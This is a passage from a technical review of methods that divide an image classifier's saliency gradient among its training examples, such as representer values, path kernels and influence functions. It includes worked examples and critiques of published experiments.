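The new lists differed between test images of one class and stayed the same when the size of the uphill step varied over a twentyfold range. They also resembled the lists from influence functions, which use the same inverse Hessian. Sui and colleagues then flipped 20% to 30% of the training labels and searched for the errors by first checking the images that contributed most to their own prediction. After checking 40% of the images, they had found about 60 more errors with the new method than with the representer method, an advantage of 3%. The advantage was about 1% on film reviews.

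The expansion is less useful for dividing a gradient map. The individual terms add up to $W - W^*$, which is tiny by design, so almost the whole gradient comes from the part that all images share equally. With 10,000 training images, each map would be about 1/10,000 of the full input gradient plus an individual correction, and the corrections would nearly cancel when summed over the training set. The original objection also still applies, because $H$ covers only the last layer.

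DualView, the method that swaps in a support vector machine, has the same limit. Yolcu and colleagues draw its heatmaps by splitting a training image's share of the score among the features and passing each part back to the pixels. The heatmaps therefore divide the support vector machine's score rather than its gradient. In one example, where the network mistook a slanted 9 for a 3, the heatmaps matched three horizontal strokes in training images of 3s to parts of the 9. Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2025) have since published the method in a journal under a new name, in *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA*.

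The DualView experiments also give some evidence of what a method loses by using only the last layer. Yolcu and colleagues merged the original classes at random into larger ones, trained networks on the merged labels, and checked whether the top training image came from the same original class as the test image. Their comparison includes a similarity method that compares gradients with respect to all of a network's parameters, which they approximated for CIFAR-10 with a random projection to save time.

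| Method | Layers compared | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representer values | Last | 0.300 | 0.358 |
| DualView | Last | 0.663 | 0.486 |
| Gradient similarity | All | 0.975 | 0.841 |
| Random choice | | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Training a network on merged labels does little to separate the original classes in its last layer, but its earlier layers may still separate them, which would explain the gap. Part of the gap may also come from the gradient similarity dividing by the length of the training image's gradient, which stops a few images with large gradients from topping every list. The test measures resemblance, which is not necessarily the same as influence on the prediction.

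### Following all the layers through training

Gradient descent provides a natural way to credit every layer, because each step is already a sum over training images. Let $\theta_m$ be all the parameters after $m$ steps and $\epsilon$ the step size. Then

$$\theta_{m+1} = \theta_m - \epsilon \sum_i \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta_m),$$

and image $i$ moves the parameters by $-\epsilon \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta_m)$. The change in a test image's logit over the step is the integral of its slope along the straight line from $\theta_m$ to $\theta_{m+1}$. Writing $\theta_m(t)$ for the point a fraction $t$ of the way along,

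$$s_c(x;\theta_{m+1}) - s_c(x;\theta_m) = -\epsilon \sum_i \int_0^1 \nabla_\theta s_c(x;\theta_m(t))^\top\, \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta_m)\, dt.$$

Adding up all the steps turns the final logit into the starting logit plus one term for each training image.

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, derived this for infinitely small steps, when training follows a smooth path. He wrote each training image's term as a weight times a similarity. The similarity, which he calls the path kernel, is the dot product of the parameter gradients of the model's output at the training and test images, integrated along the path. The weight is an average of the loss derivative over the path. Unlike a representer weight, it depends on the test image, so differentiating only the similarity would give the wrong map.

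*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) makes the result exact for the finite steps of real training by treating the two gradients differently, as in the formula above. The training image's gradient stays fixed during a step because the optimiser computes it once, at the start, while the test image's gradient varies along the line.

Domingos expected the smooth path to be a good approximation in practice, since training diverges unless the step size is small. Bell and colleagues tested this on a convolutional network for MNIST digits. When they evaluated the test gradient at a single point per step, which corresponds to the earlier approximation, the reconstructed outputs matched the network's poorly. They needed an integral with 200 points per step to get an accurate match.

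Differentiating with respect to the test pixels gives the map version:

$$\nabla_x s_c(x;\theta_T) = \nabla_x s_c(x;\theta_0) + \sum_i M_i(x),$$

$$M_i(x) = -\epsilon \sum_m \int_0^1 \nabla_x \Big[ \nabla_\theta s_c(x;\theta_m(t))^\top\, \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta_m) \Big]\, dt.$$

$M_i$ is a training-point map for the whole of training. Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, proposes this division in the closing chapter, as a way to trace adversarial perturbations back to training data. (The formula printed there omits the step size and the loss derivative.)

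For example, let a network have a single feature $u^\top x$, where $x$ is an image of two pixels, the first showing an object and the second its background. The last layer multiplies the feature by $v$, so the logit is $v\,u^\top x$ and the input gradient is $vu$. Training starts at $v = 1$ and $u = (1, 0)$, so the feature ignores the background at first. The training images are A, which is $(1, 0)$, and B, which is $(0, 1)$. For both, $-\epsilon\, \partial L_i/\partial s = 0.5$, so training pushes the logit up. After one step on both images, $v = 1.5$ and $u = (1.5, 0.5)$, and the input gradient is $(2.25, 0.75)$.

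| Source | Through the last layer, $v$ | Through the feature, $u$ | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | | | (1, 0) |
| A | (0.625, 0.125) | (0.625, 0) | (1.25, 0.125) |
| B | (0, 0) | (0, 0.625) | (0, 0.625) |
| Sum | | | (2.25, 0.75) |

B did not change the last layer, because the feature did not respond to B at the start. B only made the feature respond to the background, so a method that counted only changes in $v$ would give it no credit. The example also shows why the integral matters. Evaluating the test gradient only at the start of the step gives $(1, 0)$ for A and $(0, 0.5)$ for B, and the total, $(2, 0.5)$, is too small.

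A gets 0.125 on the background, although its own background is blank, because A raised $v$ while B was raising the background entry of $u$, and the straight line splits their joint effect equally. Bell and colleagues point out that other routes between two sets of parameters are also valid, and that changing the parameters one after another reproduces the outputs just as well. In the example, changing $v$ before $u$ gives A 0 and B 0.75 on the background, and the reverse order gives them 0.25 and 0.5. So this division depends on a convention, as the representer division does when the last layer has a bias. Smaller steps reduce this dependence, because the product of two changes shrinks faster than either change alone.

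### What an exact division requires

This decomposition requires saving the network's parameters after every training step, as Bell and colleagues did. For a network with a million parameters of four bytes each, saving 10,000 steps takes 40 gigabytes. If the network was trained on small random batches, the decomposition also requires a record of which images were in each batch, because an image gets credit only for the steps that used it.

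The computation is also heavy. A fairly efficient approach handles one test pixel at a time, averages the mixed derivative over each step, and multiplies the result by every training image's gradient. For one MNIST test image, with 784 pixels, 1,000 steps and 200 points per step, this requires about 157 million backward passes.

Weight decay makes the division less complete here, because, as Domingos notes, a penalty adds its own term to the output, and that term doesn't belong to any training image. In the representer theorem, by contrast, the penalty allows $w_c$ to be a sum over training images.

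ReLU networks cause another problem for maps that they don't cause for logits. The logit changes continuously as the parameters move, but the input gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off. In the first two-pixel example, the second feature was $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and the image had $x_1 + x_2 = 1.02$. If a training step lowers the constant from $-1$ to $-1.05$, the feature switches off and the input gradient jumps from $(5, 2)$ to $(2, -1)$. The mixed derivative in the formula for $M_i$ is zero both before and after the switch, so adding integration points doesn't capture the jump, and the maps don't add up to the gradient.

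One remedy is to evaluate the integral first and then differentiate it, instead of differentiating the integrand. Each training image should then get a share of the jump in proportion to how much it was changing the unit's input when the unit switched. A network with smooth activation functions has no jumps, so the formula holds as written.

### Networks that start from pretrained weights

The starting gradient $\nabla_x s_c(x;\theta_0)$ is the part of the final gradient that is not assigned to any training image. Bell and colleagues remove the corresponding term for the outputs by setting the last layer to zero before training, which makes the network's starting output the same for every image. The starting gradient is then zero, so the whole final gradient is divided among the training images. They require this because they want an exact kernel machine, whose constant term must not depend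 on the test image. Bell's later version of the theorem drops the requirement and keeps the starting output as a separate term.

That term can be large when training starts from a pretrained network. If the starting values in the example came from pretraining, then $(1, 0)$ of the final $(2.25, 0.75)$ can't be attributed to any of the fine-tuning images. Dividing it further would require the checkpoints and data from the pretraining run.

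Fine-tuning often gives a pretrained network a new last layer, and setting that layer to zero makes the uncredited term disappear. The contributions then sum to the full gradient, but they can credit fine-tuning points with features that the pretraining data created. Suppose that pretraining produced $u = (1, 0)$ and fine-tuning starts from $v = 0$. In the first step, A raises $v$ to 0.5 and leaves $u$ unchanged, since a change in $u$ has no effect on the logit while $v$ is zero. The input gradient is now $(0.5, 0)$ and all of it is credited to A, although the feature that responds to the first pixel came from pretraining.

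### How many patterns the gradients contain

Bell measured a related set of gradients on real images. For a given test image, he differentiated the network's outputs with respect to the pixels of each *training* image. For MNIST, this gives an array of 60,000 training images by 784 pixels by 10 classes, or 470 million numbers. The array shows which parts of the training images mattered, not which parts of the test image did.

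He then summed the array over the ten classes and used a singular value decomposition to count how many independent patterns account for 95% of its variation, a number he calls the signal dimension. On an artificial problem with 100 input values, where the centres of the three classes differ in only two of them, the count was between 2 and 3, which is about right. For MNIST it was about 94 of 784, or 12%. For CIFAR it was about 1,064, which Bell gives as 34% of 3,096 input values. A 32 by 32 colour image actually has 3,072 values, which raises the share by only 0.3 percentage points, to 34.6%.

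The low figure for MNIST depends on the 95% threshold, because the array used all 784 dimensions to some extent. The sum over classes is also not the score of any one class. So these numbers suggest that the training images' influence is concentrated in relatively few patterns, but they don't establish how varied the maps $M_i$ on a test image would be.

### Influence functions applied to the gradient

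Meng, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Pair the Dots*, applied influence functions to the saliency score itself. When one training image gets slightly more weight, the optimal parameters $\hat\theta$ shift, and the input gradient shifts with them. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{d\epsilon} \nabla_x s_c(x;\hat\theta) = -D(x)\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L_i(\hat\theta), \qquad D(x) = \frac{\partial^2 s_c}{\partial x\, \partial \theta}.$$

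Here $\epsilon$ is the extra weight on image $i$, not a step size, and $H$ covers all the parameters. $D(x)$ has a row for each pixel and a column for each parameter, so the result is a map on the test image. The path formula contains the same mixed derivative but multiplies it by the parameter updates that image $i$ contributed during training, whereas the influence function uses a single estimate, made at the end of training, of how the parameters respond to the extra weight.

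These maps do not add up to the input gradient. If training without a regularization penalty has reached a minimum, the maps sum to zero because the loss gradients of all the training images do. The maps also leave out the effect of ReLUs switching on or off, since an infinitely small change in the parameters does not switch any. They also have the weaknesses of influence functions in deep networks.

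Meng and colleagues worked with text, so they took derivatives with respect to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in the model. They used the probability of a label instead of its logit and added up the derivatives for each word. To find which words in a training sentence mattered, they replaced each word with a placeholder for unknown words and recomputed the influence.

When a model relied on "loved" in a short film review, nearly all of the training sentences most responsible for this contained "love" or "loved". One of the sentences found for a TreeLSTM, an older kind of language model, used "love" in a different sense, as part of "love story". Another model misclassified a negative review because it relied on "best" in the phrase "the best way", and several of the training sentences most responsible used "best" as praise. These examples are plausible, but a simple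 search for overlapping words would have found many of the same sentences.

Their retraining experiments are a stronger test. For each test example, they used the influence scores to choose a training example and swapped one of its words for a synonym, aiming to make the model rely less on the word it should rely on. They then retrained BERT on the altered data. With one edited training example per test example, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 68.1% on IMDB film reviews and from 94.4% to 76.8% on AG News articles. With 20, it fell to 0% on IMDB and 6.9% on AG News.

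The edits clearly had an effect, but they were substantial. IMDB has 25,000 training reviews and 25,000 test reviews, so even one edit per test review can alter a large part of the training set. The results include no comparison with random synonym swaps, or with edits chosen by their influence on the prediction rather than on the saliency score. They also measure accuracy, not whether the model's saliency changed as predicted. When the method was used to improve accuracy instead, adding four altered training examples for each misclassified development example raised test accuracy by about one point, but adding more than eight led to overfitting.

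### A share is not the effect of removal

A training image's share of the gradient can differ in sign from the effect on the gradient of giving that image less weight in training. For example, suppose a fixed feature extractor has two features, each of which reads one pixel, so the input gradient equals the last-layer weights $w$. Image A, an object on a blank background, has features $(1, 0)$, and image B has features $(1, 1)$. Both have a target score of 1. Training minimises half the squared error, averaged over the two images, plus a penalty with $\lambda = 0.05$.

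The solution is $w = (0.85, 0.12)$, and the representer sum divides it into $(0.73, 0)$ for A and $(0.12, 0.12)$ for B. Retraining without A gives $w = (0.45, 0.45)$.

| | Object pixel | Background pixel |
|---|---|---|
| A's share of the gradient | 0.73 | 0 |
| Change if A is removed, by influence function | −0.11 | +0.09 |
| Change if A is removed, by retraining | −0.40 | +0.33 |

A has no share in the background sensitivity, but removing A nearly quadruples it. While A is in the training set, the object pixel alone has to account for A's score, which leaves little of B's score for the background pixel to explain. Without A, the two pixels are equally good predictors, and the penalty spreads the weight over both. The influence function predicts the direction of the change correctly but underestimates its size by more than a factor of three, because removing one of two images is a large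 change.

Path shares don't measure the effect of removing an image either. In the one-feature example, B's share of the background gradient was 0.625, but training without B would have lowered that gradient by the full 0.75, because A's share of it depended entirely on B. In longer training, removing an image also changes the gradients of all the other images on every later step.

Shares are a reasonable way to trace where a sensitivity came from, provided that the conventions behind them are clear. Choosing which training images to delete so that a classifier ignores backgrounds requires knowing the effect of removal, and the images with large shares may be the wrong ones to delete. The table compares the methods on these points.

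| Method | Layers it credits | Do the parts sum to the input gradient? | What one must store | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representer sum (Yeh and colleagues) | Last | Yes, for the refitted network | Training features, representer weights | How much of the last layer did this image supply? |
| Local expansion (Sui and colleagues) | Last | Approximately, but nearly all of it is an equal share for every image | Training features, last-layer Hessian | How does this image pull the last layer back to its optimum? |
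| DualView heatmaps (Yolcu and colleagues) | Last | No, they divide the substitute's score | Training features, support vector weights | Which parts of the images link them in the substitute's score? |
| Path maps (Bell) | All trained layers | Yes, with the starting gradient, any penalty term and all ReLU jumps included | Parameters after every step, training data, record of batches | How much did this image's pushes change the gradient during training? |
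| Influence on the gradient (Meng and colleagues) | All layers in the Hessian | No, without a penalty they sum to zero | Final parameters, training data | How would the gradient change if this image had more weight? |

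## What inspection of published maps shows about objects and backgrounds

Yeh and colleagues observed that the maps for training images that show an animal clearly tend to focus on the animal, while the maps for images with more background put more weight on the background. This pattern doesn't follow from the algebra, and the published evidence for it is a single figure with eight maps. If the pattern held in general, the maps could help find the photographs that lead a classifier to rely on scenery.

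### The zebra and the moose

They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Animals with Attributes, a collection of animal photographs, until it classified over 90% of the test images correctly, and then refitted its last layer. For one zebra test image and one moose test image, they took the top four training images by representer value and used SmoothGrad to draw each training image's map on the test image.

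The test zebra's full map was brightest around its face. Of the four training images, the fourth showed a zebra's face most clearly, and its map focused most strongly on the test zebra's head. The other three maps had relatively more weight on the background than on the face. For the moose, the first three training images showed distinctive features of the body, and their maps highlighted the moose. The fourth contained more background, and its map highlighted the moose less.

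The formula for a training-point map makes this pattern plausible, because a photograph that strongly activates the network's face features gives more weight to the Jacobian rows for those features. But it doesn't guarantee that a photograph with a clear face activates them more than other zebra photographs do, or that the difference is large enough to see.

### How much eight maps can show

In each of the two sets of four, one training image and one map stand out, and the map belongs to that image. If the maps were unrelated to the content of the photographs, this match would occur by chance one time in four for each animal and one time in sixteen for both. That is weak evidence even if the judgments were made blind, and the paper does not mention blinding or explain how the two test images were chosen.

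Readers do not all see the same thing in the maps. In notes from a reading group at Colorado State University, Rimkus (2020) questioned whether the fourth zebra map focuses on the head and thought it focuses on the body. This is only one reader's impression, but the contrast between that map and the other three depends on whether it focuses on the head. The criterion also changes between the two animals, from the zebra's face to the moose's body.

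The zebra example also shows that the top four maps may reveal little about the total. Three of them highlight the background more than the face, yet the full map highlights the face more. Either the fourth map has much larger values than the others, or some of the thousands of maps left out of the figure make up the difference, perhaps by cancelling the background. The paper gives no common brightness scale that would help decide between these possibilities.

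The section also omits the noise level and the number of noisy copies. Smilkov and colleagues noted that the best noise level varies between images, so a reader can't tell whether the contrast between face and background would remain under a different setting.

Conference reviewers of the paper by Yeh and colleagues raised similar concerns. One called the explanations mostly qualitative and somewhat subjective, and asked for more examples. Another lowered their score after the discussion, partly because neither the paper nor the reply to reviewers included a measurement of how much the chosen training images mattered.

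### Which part of the training photograph?

Yeh and colleagues describe the background features in the training images as spurious. A map on the test image can't establish that those backgrounds caused anything, because the map depends on the training photograph only through its feature vector. Suppose a training photograph shows a small zebra in a wide savanna, and its map highlights the grass in the test image. The savanna may have activated the network's grass features, or the small zebra may have activated the animal features so weakly that other features dominate the map.

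One of the reviewers asked for heatmaps on the training images for this reason. The representer value $\alpha_{ic}\, f_i^\top f(x)$ offers a simple way to draw them, because one can differentiate it with respect to the pixels of the training image $x_i$ instead of the test image. With the weight held fixed, this gives the training-image map

$$\alpha_{ic}\, J(x_i)^\top f(x),$$

which takes one backward pass. It shows which pixels of the training photograph affect its similarity to the test image, although it ignores how training would have gone if those pixels had been different. If the savanna lit up in this map while the grass lit up in the other, the claim about backgrounds would have better support.

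Yolcu and colleagues present their paired heatmaps of training and test images only as examples and do not score them against object outlines. Bacha and George use attribution to regions of training images to reveal patch-based shortcuts, for which the right answer is easier to know.

### The misclassified antelopes

A second example in the paper, which involves no maps, concerns the training images behind a repeated mistake. The network misclassified 15 of the 181 antelopes in the test set, 12 of them as deer. For all 12 ("almost all", according to the figure's caption), the same four training images were among those that most lowered the antelope score. The caption says that all four images contain antelopes but are labeled as a different animal. Yeh and colleagues inferred that such labels had taught the network to suppress the antelope class when small antelopes appear with other large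 objects. They suggested removing these images or allowing several labels per image.

Finding four photographs with incomplete labels is useful, but it is less clear that they explain the 12 mistakes. Sui and colleagues found identical lists of supporting images within a predicted class, and inhibitory values come from the same product of a fixed training term and the test features. The network predicted deer for all 12 antelopes, so their features were probably similar and a shared inhibitory list is unsurprising. A better comparison would be with the 166 antelopes that the network classified correctly. If the same four photographs also top those images' inhibitory lists, they lower the antelope score in general and don't explain why the network misclassified these 12.

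A low antelope score also doesn't explain why the network predicted deer. Each training image's representer weights sum to zero over the classes, so an image that counts against antelope must count in favour of at least one other class. If the network recognises the image as an elephant, most of that support would usually go to elephant. The paper does not list the training images that raised the deer score. One of the four may have done so, because the network also mistook the antelope in it for a deer, and after a refit an image usually has a positive weight for the class that the original network predicted.

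That mistake led Yeh and colleagues to expect that most misclassified training antelopes would also be mistaken for deer. They found that the network misclassified 8 of the 863 training antelopes, 6 of them as deer. This confirms that the network confuses the two animals, but if they look alike, it would do so even without a labelling problem.

One reviewer proposed a more direct test of importance, which is to remove the training images with the largest representer values for a correctly classified test image in growing batches, retraining each time, and see when the prediction fails. For the antelopes, one could retrain without the four photographs and count how many of the 12 errors remain. Removing four other photographs with the same labels would be a control, since retraining alone can change a few predictions.

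Even a positive result would apply to whole training images, not pixels. The small antelopes seem the likely cause, but people identified them by looking at the photographs. The representer values alone do not distinguish between the antelopes, the elephants and the grass they share.

### A measurement that would test the claim

Object masks, which mark the pixels that belong to an object, would make the claim about backgrounds measurable. Let $P$ be the set of pixels that show the animal in a test image. The inside share of a map $M$ is the fraction of its absolute value that falls on the animal:

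$$S(M) = \frac{\sum_{j \in P} |M_j|}{\sum_j |M_j|}.$$

A uniform map would have an inside share equal to the fraction of the picture that the animal occupies, so that fraction is the natural baseline. The representer weight cancels out of $S$ for a single map. One can then test whether, within a class, training images where the animal fills more of the frame have maps with a higher inside share. This requires masks for the training images as well, and many test images.

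The inside share doesn't require a map to cover the whole animal. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) points out that a good map should cover only the parts a classifier uses, which may be only the face. A measure of overlap between the map and the mask would give the zebra's full map a lower score because it is concentrated on the face.

*Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation with Attribution Equilibrium* (2022) used a related measure, the outside–inside ratio, which compares relevance outside the mask with relevance inside it. On 4,276 ImageNet images with masks, the paper's method did best on this ratio but slightly worse than some others on mean average precision, another mask-based score. Reporting more than one measure would therefore be sensible.

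The average inside share of individual maps can differ greatly from that of the full gradient. In the earlier example with two object pixels and one background pixel, the maps of A, B and C have inside shares of 1, 0.43 and 0, which average 0.48. Their sum, $(1.3, 0.65, 0.2)$, has an inside share of 0.91, because B and C mostly cancel on the background. It is therefore also necessary to measure how much of the full gradient $g$ the top $k$ maps recover together:

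$$R_k = 1 - \frac{\lVert g - \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} M_i \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2}.$$

A value of 1 means that they reproduce the gradient exactly, and a negative value means that they approximate it worse than a blank map would. In the example, ranking by representer value puts A first and B second. A recovers 0.93 of the gradient, both alone and together with B. But on the background pixel, adding B lowers the recovery from 0 to $-3$, because A and B together put 0.6 there and the gradient is only 0.2. Since the claim is about backgrounds, one should calculate $R_k$ separately inside and outside the mask.

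Both measurements need a comparison with random training images of the same class. All the maps share the test image's Jacobian, and training images of one class often have similar feature vectors, so a randomly chosen zebra photograph might also produce a map focused on the test zebra. If random zebras do as well as the top four, the ranking gives no evidence that those four have a special role. The comparison should also include maps computed after subtracting the average feature vector, because this subtraction changes the individual maps but not their sum when the bias is unpenalised.

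A suitable dataset already exists. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, introduced RIVAL10, about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes. It has masks for the whole object and for 18 attributes, including ears, horns and manes, which could help to test the finer claim about heads and bodies. Their classifiers consist of frozen feature extractors with a newly trained linear layer. Adding the penalty and training that layer to convergence would satisfy the representer theorem without a refit. (Many of the extractors had been pretrained on ImageNet, however, and may already have seen some of the test photographs.)

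For other collections, software can draw the masks. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) used GroundedSAM, a tool that outlines objects named in a text prompt, and compared its masks with those of ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines. On average, the area shared by the two masks was 0.93 of the area they covered together. The prompt also asked for "foreground objects" so that the masks would include distracting objects such as a bucket. A test of whether maps focus on the labelled animal would need masks that exclude these distracting objects.

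The computation is feasible. Computing the complete ResNet-50 Jacobians of 500 test images takes one backward pass per feature for each image, or about a million passes in total, and gives the unsmoothed maps for every training image. Smoothing over 50 noisy copies would raise the total to about 51 million. Computing smoothed maps for only 40 training images per test image, 20 from the top of the ranking and 20 chosen at random, would reduce it to about a million.

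### The nearest later studies

A short search of the literature up to September 2026 found no study that had made this measurement. Moayeri and colleagues measured how well saliency maps align with object masks and sorted images by this alignment to find misleading backgrounds, but they did not divide the maps among training images. They also added noise to the object or to the background and compared the loss of accuracy. These noise tests revealed trends that saliency maps alone had not shown, including that adversarial training made ResNets relatively more sensitive to backgrounds. A high inside share would therefore not be enough to show that a classifier ignores the background.

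Song, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Object Localization with Representer Point Selection*, used a representer sum to find objects without labels. They weighted each patch of each training image by the length of its feature vector, assuming that long vectors usually mark objects. The weighted sum of these patches' features gives a foreground detector, which they apply to each patch of a test image. They report better localization than earlier unsupervised methods. But their maps show activations, not gradients, and the detector responds to any prominent object, so the results do not show where one training image makes a classifier sensitive.

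The closest study in method is *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* by Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), who fitted a linear classifier to predict a gorilla's sex from the internal activations of a network trained to recognise individual gorillas. They then used representer values to find the smallest set of training images that accounts for 90% of the attribution. This measure is cumulative, like $R_k$, but it applies to the classifier's score rather than its gradient. Young adult males, which are hard to tell from females, were four times as common in that set as in the training data.

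They also retrained the sex classifier with each gorilla left out in turn. Removing those with the largest representer shares generally had the largest effects, but some of these removals improved the classifier. No removal changed its AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) by more than 0.016. So shares do not always match the effects of removal on real photographs either.

Nolting and colleagues used Yolcu and colleagues' method to draw heatmaps for selected pairs of training and test images of gorillas, and judged the heatmaps by eye. Most highlighted the face and parts of the body that differ between the sexes. When a female was nursing, the heatmap often highlighted the infant too, which they describe as a potential shortcut. The infant would be background under a mask of the adult alone, but part of the object under a mask of all the gorillas. Neither mask would show whether the classifier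 is wrong to use the infant, since a nursing infant is good evidence that the adult is female.

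## What planted features and interventions show

Planting a feature in the training data gives an experimenter a known answer to check a map against. A red square added to every training photograph of a sheep is certainly a shortcut, whereas it is debatable whether a classifier is wrong to rely on a nursing infant. Most such experiments used maps drawn on training images or ordinary maps of test images, but some of their lessons carry over to training-point maps through the algebra.

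### Differentiating with respect to the training pixels

Bacha and George call their method training feature attribution. It first scores each training image by how similarly that image and the test image would push the network's parameters. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on training image $i$ with respect to all the parameters, and $g_t$ is the same gradient for the test image, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

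$$S = \frac{g_i^\top g_t}{\lVert g_i \rVert\, \lVert g_t \rVert}.$$

When $S$ is positive, a small training step on image $i$ also lowers the loss on the test image. When it is negative, the step raises that loss. The second stage differentiates $S$ with respect to the pixels $x_i$ of the training image. With $\hat g$ for a gradient scaled to length 1, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{x_i} S = \frac{1}{\lVert g_i \rVert} \left(\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial x_i}\right)^{\!\top} \big(\hat g_t - S\, \hat g_i\big).$$

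The result is a training-image map.

Bacha and George preferred the cosine to influence functions partly because it needs no inverse Hessian. They also found that influence functions often picked outliers and high-loss images. Dividing by the gradients' lengths reduces this problem. They showed that an influence function normalised in a similar way ranks training images much as the cosine does when the damping is very heavy. But heavy damping removes the effect of the curvature, so the cosine is best interpreted as a measure of similarity.

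These maps are as grainy as other gradient maps, so Bacha and George apply SmoothGrad, adding the noise to the training image. For Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs in 20 object categories, they averaged the maps over 50 noisy copies with 10% noise. They recommend noise between 5% and 20% of the pixel range, based on Smilkov and colleagues' advice and a grid of example maps they compared by eye.

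The maps change with the test image. In one example, the map for a training photograph of a person and a dog highlights the person when the test image is labelled "person" and the dog when it is labelled "dog".

### Earlier uses of the idea

The derivative with respect to training pixels goes back to Koh and Liang, who asked how the loss on a test image would change if one altered a training image slightly. They moved a small amount of weight in the training objective from the original image to the altered copy. In the notation above, the derivative of the test loss with respect to the alteration is

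$$-\left(\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial x_i}\right)^{\!\top} H^{-1} g_t$$

per unit of weight moved. It contains the same mixed derivative as the cosine formula, but keeps the inverse Hessian.

They used the derivative mainly for attacks. With a network that distinguished dogs from fish, they looked for invisible changes to the training images that would flip a prediction after retraining. Altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough to flip the prediction for 57% of the 591 test images that the network had classified correctly. Altering ten was enough for all but one. In pixel space, the changes were less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but in the network's feature space they were about as large as that average distance. So pixels with a large derivative need not form anything that a person would recognise.

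Koh and Liang note that the derivative can help to identify the responsible features of a training example, so Bacha and George are too harsh when they write that the earlier work did not recognise its potential for explanation. Koh and Liang also tried this in a case where they knew the answer. They predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, using 127 features per patient. Of the 24 children in the data, 3 had returned. They deleted 20 of the children who had not, so that 3 of the remaining 4 had, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The problem was not apparent from the model's coefficients, because 14 features had larger ones than the indicator for being a child. For one misclassified child, the influence scores of the four training children were 30 to 40 times those of the next most influential patients, and the derivative showed that the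 child indicator contributed significantly to those scores. This is a good result, but the model was a logistic regression on named features, not a deep network on pixels.

The idea next appeared in research on text. Han and colleagues used influence functions to look for artifacts, which are words or patterns that go with a label only because of how people collected the data. They scored whole training texts. Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues coined the term "training-feature attribution" in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021). Their example is a toxic-tweet classifier that relies on exclamation marks. For the harmless message "yo! that's sick", a ranking of training examples might return "shut up!" without showing which part mattered. The combined method also highlights the exclamation mark in that training example. They found that the combination could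 outperform other methods on several benchmarks with known artifacts, and a small user study gave similar results. Text is an easier case than images because a single word, unlike a single pixel, usually means something.

*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) linked training examples to phrases and image regions in vision-language models. It uses learned features shared by text and images, so it doesn't rely on single pixels.

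### One feature of one training point

Bacha and George also give an example that one can solve by hand. A linear model $w^\top x$ has to learn the rule $y = x_1 + x_2$ by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. All the training points but one lie on the first axis, so only the last point, $(0, c)$, contains any evidence about the second feature. For a test point $(0, t)$ and a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the model predicts

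$$\frac{t c^2}{c^2 + \lambda}.$$

Splitting this prediction among the training points, and then among their features, correctly attributes all of it to the second feature of the last point.

However, the calculation uses the exact decomposition available in ridge regression, and the cosine formula gives a very different result. Let the training points be $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, with $\lambda = 1$ and the test point $(0, 2)$. The fitted weights are $(0.5, 0.5)$. The loss gradients are $(-0.5, 0)$ and $(0, -0.5)$ for the training points, and $(0, -2)$ for the test point.

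| Training point | Exact share of the prediction, by feature | Cosine with the test point | Derivative of the cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) |

The point that supplied the whole prediction gets a blank map because its cosine is already at its maximum, so no small change can raise it. The irrelevant point gets a bright second feature, even though that feature's value there is zero, because adding some of it would make the point relevant. The exact split measures how much a feature contributed, while the derivative measures how much changing the feature would make the two points more alike. In a deep network, two different photographs will seldom have a cosine of exactly 1, so their maps will seldom be blank, but the two measures still differ in this way.

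### Keeping only the brightest pixels

Bacha and George tested their maps with an intervention on CIFAR-10. They trained a small network on 90% of the training set and held out the other 10%. For each of 50 test images, they chose the 20 highest-scoring images from the held-out 10% and drew a smoothed map for each, using 30 noisy copies at a noise level of 5%. In each chosen image, they kept only the pixels that were brightest in its map and replaced the others with the dataset's average colour. They then took a single gradient step on the masked image and measured the change in the test image's loss. As a baseline, they kept the same number of pixels at random.

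| Pixels kept | Loss change, random pixels | Loss change, brightest pixels | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.083 | −0.156 | −0.073 (−0.116 to −0.030) |
| 20% | +0.083 | −0.078 | −0.161 (−0.215 to −0.108) |
| 50% | −0.009 | −0.066 | −0.058 (−0.100 to −0.015) |
| 70% | −0.079 | −0.100 | −0.021 (−0.057 to +0.016) |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 |

The brightest pixels helped more than random ones at every setting up to 60%, and at 70% the gap was no longer significant. This is some evidence that the maps highlight useful pixels, but the baseline is weak. Scattered random pixels break up every shape in the picture, and about half of the gap at 20% comes from the random pixels making the loss worse. A random connected region of the same area would be a fairer comparison. Using the map from a different test image would show whether the bright pixels are specific to the image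 being tested.

Oddly, the brightest 10% of pixels lowered the loss more than the brightest 20% or even 70% did. An image that is mostly flat colour looks unlike anything in the training data, and the network's response to such images probably accounts for some of these changes in loss.

The 95% intervals treat the 1,000 pairs of images as independent, although the pairs share 50 test images. In the worst case, where the 20 results for each test image are perfectly correlated, the interval at 20% would be about 4.5 times as wide and would include zero.

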